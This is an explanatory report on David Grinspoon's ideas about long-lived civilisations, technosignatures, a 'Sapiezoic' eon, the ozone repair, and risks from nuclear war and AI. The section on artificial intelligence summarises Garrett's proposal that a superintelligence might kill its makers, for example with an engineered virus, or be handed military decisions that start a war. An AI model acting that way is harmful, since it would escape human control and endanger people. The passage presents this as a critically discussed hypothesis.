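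Gases are the more promising of the two. Henry Lin, Gonzalo Gonzalez Abad and Abraham Loeb calculated that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect the industrial gases tetrafluoromethane and trichlorofluoromethane at ten times their levels on Earth. This applies only to an Earth-like planet that passes in front of a white dwarf, the small remnant of a dead star. Tetrafluoromethane has a half-life of about 50,000 years, so it could outlast the industry that made it. Ordinary pollution is probably a brief phase, because its makers either clean it up or die out. A greenhouse gas that a civilisation kept adding to warm its planet could remain as long as the civilisation did, so it would be a better sign of Grinspoon's survivors.

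Other searches are less suited to finding the kind of civilisation Grinspoon expects to last. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) lists waste heat, artificial lighting, altered surfaces and giant structures among the possible targets. Waste heat and giant structures are easiest to detect when a civilisation uses enormous amounts of energy, and Grinspoon expects lasting civilisations not to. Frank and colleagues argue that the civilisations we detect will probably be old, because long-lived ones can be detected over a longer period, but they admit that sustainability may make them hard to detect. An artefact would be much clearer evidence than an unusual spectrum. Haqq-Misra and Baum would search our own solar system for probes, which could be one to ten metres across and have gone unnoticed so far.

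NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory is meant to photograph Earth-sized planets around Sun-like stars and analyse their light, probably not before the 2040s. Its main purpose would be to search for life, but the same spectra could reveal artificial gases. If the Galaxy held 5 million immortal civilisations, there would be on average one for about every 6,000 stars in our neighbourhood. A telescope that could examine a few dozen Earth-like planets would most likely miss them all, even if every one had filled its air with artificial gas. If their technology were truly indistinguishable from nature, no telescope could detect it, so Grinspoon's idea is testable only if the technology is merely hard to distinguish.

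## What does Grinspoon conclude about humanity's chances?

In *Earth in Human Hands*, Grinspoon thinks humanity can still be one of the civilisations that last rather than one that ends early, provided people learn to manage their effect on the planet deliberately. His main evidence is that people have already repaired one kind of damage to the whole Earth.

### Four kinds of planetary change

Grinspoon sorts the upheavals in Earth's history into four kinds, according to their causes. Seattle Astronomy's *Grinspoon* (2017), a report of a talk he gave about *Earth in Human Hands*, and The Space Review's review of the book list them in the same order.

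| Kind of change | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First: random | events that no living thing controls | asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions |
| Second: biological | organisms with no awareness of their effect | bacteria filling the air with oxygen |
| Third: inadvertent | a technological species that did not intend the effect | warming from fossil fuels |
| Fourth: intentional | a species that acts on its planet on purpose | the repair of the ozone layer |

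Cyanobacteria caused a global disaster long before humans did. About 2.5 billion years ago, they began to release oxygen, which was poisonous to most other life at the time. The oxygen also destroyed much of the methane that kept the planet warm, and the Earth froze over until volcanoes had emitted enough carbon dioxide to thaw it. Grinspoon joked that the cyanobacteria presumably never discussed that they were starting to ruin the world. He has hope for humanity because people can discuss the damage they cause.

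In *A Planet With Brains?*, Grinspoon (2016) describes the present as unstable because humans gained influence over the whole planet before they gained control of themselves. Technology now drives self-reinforcing changes. A species can supply feedback that pushes the planet back towards stability, but only if it acts on the problems it notices.

### From an epoch to an eon

The Anthropocene is the proposed name for the time in which human activity is a main force changing the Earth. The Breakthrough Institute's *Moving On from the Anthropocene* recounts how a subcommission of geologists voted in March 2024 against recognising it as an epoch that began in the 1950s, after a working group had deliberated for about 15 years. The vote makes little difference to Grinspoon's argument, because he is more interested in how the Anthropocene will end than in when it began.

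Grinspoon distinguishes the present, accidental stage of the Anthropocene from a mature one, in which people would understand their influence and use it well. In the 2017 talk he called this later stage "the true Anthropocene" and said it was only in its infancy. He calls a planet that has reached it Terra Sapiens, or "wise Earth". Terra Sapiens closely resembles the mature technosphere that he later described with Frank and Walker.

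If that stage lasted, it could be much more than an epoch. Epochs typically last millions of years and are fairly common in the geological record, but geologists divide Earth's entire history into only four eons. The Hadean was a time of heat and bombardment. The Archean began about 4 billion years ago, roughly when life did, and the Proterozoic began when cyanobacteria started to release oxygen. The Phanerozoic began about 540 million years ago with the spread of complex animals and plants. Grinspoon proposes that a fifth eon, the Sapiezoic, may now be starting, in which thought becomes a lasting part of how the planet works.

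According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his 2017 talk *Earth in Human Hands*, Grinspoon suggests that distant astronomers could have detected the upheaval in the atmosphere at the start of the Proterozoic, and later the glow of forest fires on the Earth's night side. Now they could see cities. But an eon has to last hundreds of millions of years, and industrial civilisation has lasted about 200 years, a millionth of 200 million. Grinspoon calls the name "hopeful" and "aspirational".

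The comparison with earlier eons also has a weakness. Photosynthesis spread without coordination because it benefited each bacterium that used it. Managing a planet requires people to make sacrifices for strangers and later generations, which natural selection does not favour in the same way.

### The ozone layer

The repair of the ozone layer is Grinspoon's main evidence that people can cooperate in this way. In the 1970s, research on Venus's atmosphere helped scientists realise that chlorine destroys ozone. Others worked out that CFCs, then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were releasing chlorine into the Earth's stratosphere. Some people called the danger a hoax, and opponents tried to discredit the research and presented their own science. Governments nevertheless agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and chemists developed substitutes that did not harm the ozone layer.

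The Library of Congress (2025) describes the ozone layer as healing. In 2017, Grinspoon expected full recovery to take about another fifty years. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme made a similar estimate in their *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2022*, which expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow mainly because CFCs already in the air take roughly 50 to 100 years to break down, though Grinspoon attributed the delay to the slow reactions that re-create ozone. Countries will therefore have to keep to the agreement for almost eighty years for the ozone layer to recover fully.

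Grinspoon calls the case "an existence proof" that people can change the planet for the better on purpose, but he concedes that global warming will in some ways be harder to fix. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and affordable substitutes existed. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so replacing them means rebuilding much of the economy.

The response to ozone depletion, as an existence proof, also shows only that people can solve a global problem once. In Grinspoon's account, a civilisation lasts only if its risk of destruction keeps falling, so people would have to get better at solving such problems with practice. They had time to learn about ozone depletion because the damage built up over decades while scientists measured it, but they would not have that time in a nuclear war.

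### Apprentice planetary engineers

Asteroids are a promising next case. Grinspoon likes to point out that the dinosaurs had no space programme. In September 2022, six years after his book appeared, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its twelve-hour orbit by about half an hour. Dimorphos is only about 160 metres across, but the test showed that people can change an asteroid's path.

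Grinspoon expects that in 10,000 to 50,000 years people will need a way to prevent ice ages. In her *'Earth in Human Hands'* interview, Redd asked him whether the Earth might need ice ages. He replied that the same reasoning could excuse the mass extinction that humans now threaten to cause. But he admitted that he could not say how many extinctions a well-managed planet should allow, and that control would force people to choose the Earth's temperature and the size of its population. He also accepted that a steadier climate would prevent some new species from evolving.

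Grinspoon uses "geoengineering" broadly, to include planting forests, repairing the ozone layer and agreeing to cut emissions. He opposes any rush to dim the Sun by spraying material into the stratosphere. He wants people to see themselves as "apprentice planetary engineers" who reduce the harm they are doing, take steps they know are safe and study the Earth until they can attempt more.

This advice assumes the apprenticeship can last long enough. If the planet warms faster than countries cut their emissions, people may have to choose between severe damage and a method they have hardly tested. Grinspoon's caution is a good reason to start the research early, but it doesn't settle what to do then.

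### Who would decide?

Grinspoon asked a group of scientists and writers about humanity's chances of survival at his Library of Congress symposium on 12 September 2013. The programme in *Symposium on the Longevity of Human Civilization* (David, 2013) lists ten panellists, including Shostak, Haqq-Misra and the science-fiction writer Kim Stanley Robinson.

In *The Longevity of Human Civilizations*, Mullen (2013) reports that Grinspoon considered global warming the most imminent threat to human survival. Grinspoon did not think people could escape it by giving up technology, which he said nine billion people would need to live well. "We can't go backwards," he said. Robinson, more starkly, called existing economic systems unjust and inefficient, and said that people could no longer muddle along: "It's either utopia or catastrophe." Grinspoon also expects civilisations to go one of two ways,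 but Robinson's warning implies that humanity has much less time to learn.

The discussion also showed that no global "we" yet existed to make such decisions. The anthropologist Rick Potts noted that environmentalists in North America promote wilderness, while those in Germany, India and elsewhere have other priorities. Live Science's *Can the Planet (and Humans) Survive Technology?* reports that he compared the lack of shared responsibility to the tragedy of the commons, in which people acting in their own interest use up a shared resource. Grinspoon said people would have to define their values better before they could say what "saving the world" meant.

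This is another reason why the ozone case may not be a good precedent. Nobody had to debate how much ozone the Earth should have, because every country was better off with the natural amount. Countries could reasonably disagree about the best temperature, since a degree of warming that ruins harvests in one may lengthen the growing season in another. As people move from repairing damage to choosing a climate, they will increasingly need the "we" that the panel could not find.

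### How optimistic is he?

When his year at the Library ended, Grinspoon told Steinhauer, in *Inquiring Minds*, that he had "become more optimistic" because a global community was slowly forming. He also compared humanity to someone who wakes up at the wheel of a truck without knowing how to drive. In 2016, he wrote that humans "could prove to be the best thing that ever happened" to the Earth. In each case he described what people might achieve, without estimating how likely it was.

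The stronger claim often attributed to Grinspoon, that humans are "more likely than not" to cooperate and avoid the threats they face, is Many Worlds' summary of his book. The same article also paraphrases him as seeing the movement towards a sustainable planet as irreversible, and expecting that by 2100 fossil fuels would be largely gone and the population would probably have stabilised.

The population forecast looks sound. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projected a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall. The fossil fuel forecast is much less secure. In one scenario in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, based on policies already in force, demand for oil and gas is still growing in 2050, which would leave only fifty years for almost the entire decline. The claim that progress is irreversible is even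 harder to defend, because the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice since 2017.

Grinspoon also finds hope in prehistory. He writes that humans came close to extinction about 75,000 years ago, probably because of a volcanic winter, and that their ancestors had survived a devastating ice age before that. He credits language and new forms of cooperation for their survival. But Hanson's warning applies here too. Only survivors can look back on such escapes, so past escapes are weak evidence about the odds of surviving the next threat.

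He has since kept this conditional view. In a later statement to ideaXme, which republished chapters of *Earth in Human Hands*, he called this a time of "huge peril but also of great potential" and said that people must learn to manage themselves. He was due to speak in London in June 2026. The organisers' notice, SXSW London's *Can a Planet be Intelligent?* (2026), raises the possibility that humanity might become the first civilisation to consciously manage a planet, although many others have already done so if Grinspoon is right about the Galaxy.

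### Artificial intelligence

The tasks Grinspoon set out in 2016 range from energy and farming to the ageing Sun, but do not include controlling artificial intelligence (AI). He addressed a related question in 2017, when someone asked why people worry more about engineers tampering with genetic code than with digital code. He suggested that people may be more frightened of monsters they can imagine than of ones they can't.

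The radio astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI ends nearly all civilisations within 100 to 200 years of their becoming detectable. He suggests that rival groups might hand military decisions to AI and accidentally start a nuclear war. Or a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than its makers, might decide they were a nuisance and kill them, for example with an engineered virus. Settlements on other planets could provide a refuge, but he expects superintelligence to arrive first, perhaps within decades, because computing is advancing much faster than space travel.

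He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. He assumes that the three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1, and that the three factors for life, intelligence and technology multiply to another 0.1, which he calls optimistic. The number of civilisations in the Galaxy, N, is then 0.01 × L, or one to two. The lifetime comes from his scenario, not from any measurement, and the result also requires almost every civilisation to fail. At his rate of one new civilisation a century, the Galaxy would have produced 50 million in 5 billion years. If one in a million of those learned to control AI and never died out, 50 of them would exist today.

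The larger difficulty is that Garrett's argument explains the silence only if the AI usually perishes too. A superintelligence that killed its makers would itself be an advanced technology, and Garrett writes that it would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. The nuclear war he describes could destroy both, but the engineered virus would leave the machines intact. The same point weakens his case for settling other planets, since a colony on Mars would offer little protection from an AI that travels through space more easily than people do.

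*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that the danger is real but focuses on the civilisations that survive it. They could use autonomous industry to send small probes, archives or seed systems to other stars. This would be rational if their goal were to preserve life or knowledge, as it presumably would be for Grinspoon's lasting civilisations.

### Nuclear war

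Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, estimates how long a civilisation would last if it lived permanently with the nuclear risks of the Cold War. The calculation starts from close calls, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the false alarm of 1983 in which a Soviet satellite system reported an American attack:

yearly risk = close calls ÷ (share of close calls we know about × years) × chance that a close call leads to war

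Alfano counts seven close calls in the 41 years from 1950 to 1991. In the middle scenario, Alfano assumes that we know of half of all such incidents and that each had about a 1.1 per cent chance of leading to war. The yearly risk is then about 0.38 per cent, which gives even odds of a war within 184 years. Once Alfano allows for uncertainty in the inputs, the median falls to 161 years, with a 90 per cent range from 11 to 2,181.

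That range is so wide because the estimate depends mostly on the assumed chance of escalation, and Alfano acknowledges that there have been too few incidents to test that assumption. The calculation also treats any nuclear war as the end of a detectable civilisation. If only half of such wars had that effect, the median would roughly double.

The risk also depends on how governments deploy their weapons. In a comment printed beside Grinspoon's 2016 essay, the arms-control expert Frank von Hippel wrote that the United States and Russia each kept missiles carrying about 1,000 warheads ready to launch on warning of an attack. He argued that the United States did not need to, because it always had about 800 warheads at sea on submarines that an enemy could not target. Governments could therefore show the kind of self-control Grinspoon has in mind, and lower the risk, without first abolishing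 nuclear weapons.

Alfano calculates that an L of 161 years would mean about 6,200 times fewer detectable civilisations than an L of a million years. This holds only if civilisations that survive the nuclear danger do not last much longer, but Grinspoon expects them to. If the yearly risk started at Alfano's middle value and halved every 50 years, about 76 per cent of civilisations would never have a nuclear war. If it started at 1.55 per cent, as in Alfano's pessimistic scenario, and fell at the same rate, a third would still avoid one.

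The only close call Alfano counts between 1991 and 2020 came in 1995, when Russian forces briefly thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an attack. This suggests that the risk has fallen, but the evidence is weak. If each of the eight incidents had been equally likely to happen in any year since 1950, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of at most one happening after 1990. The count also stops before February 2022, when Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on heightened alert during the invasion of Ukraine.
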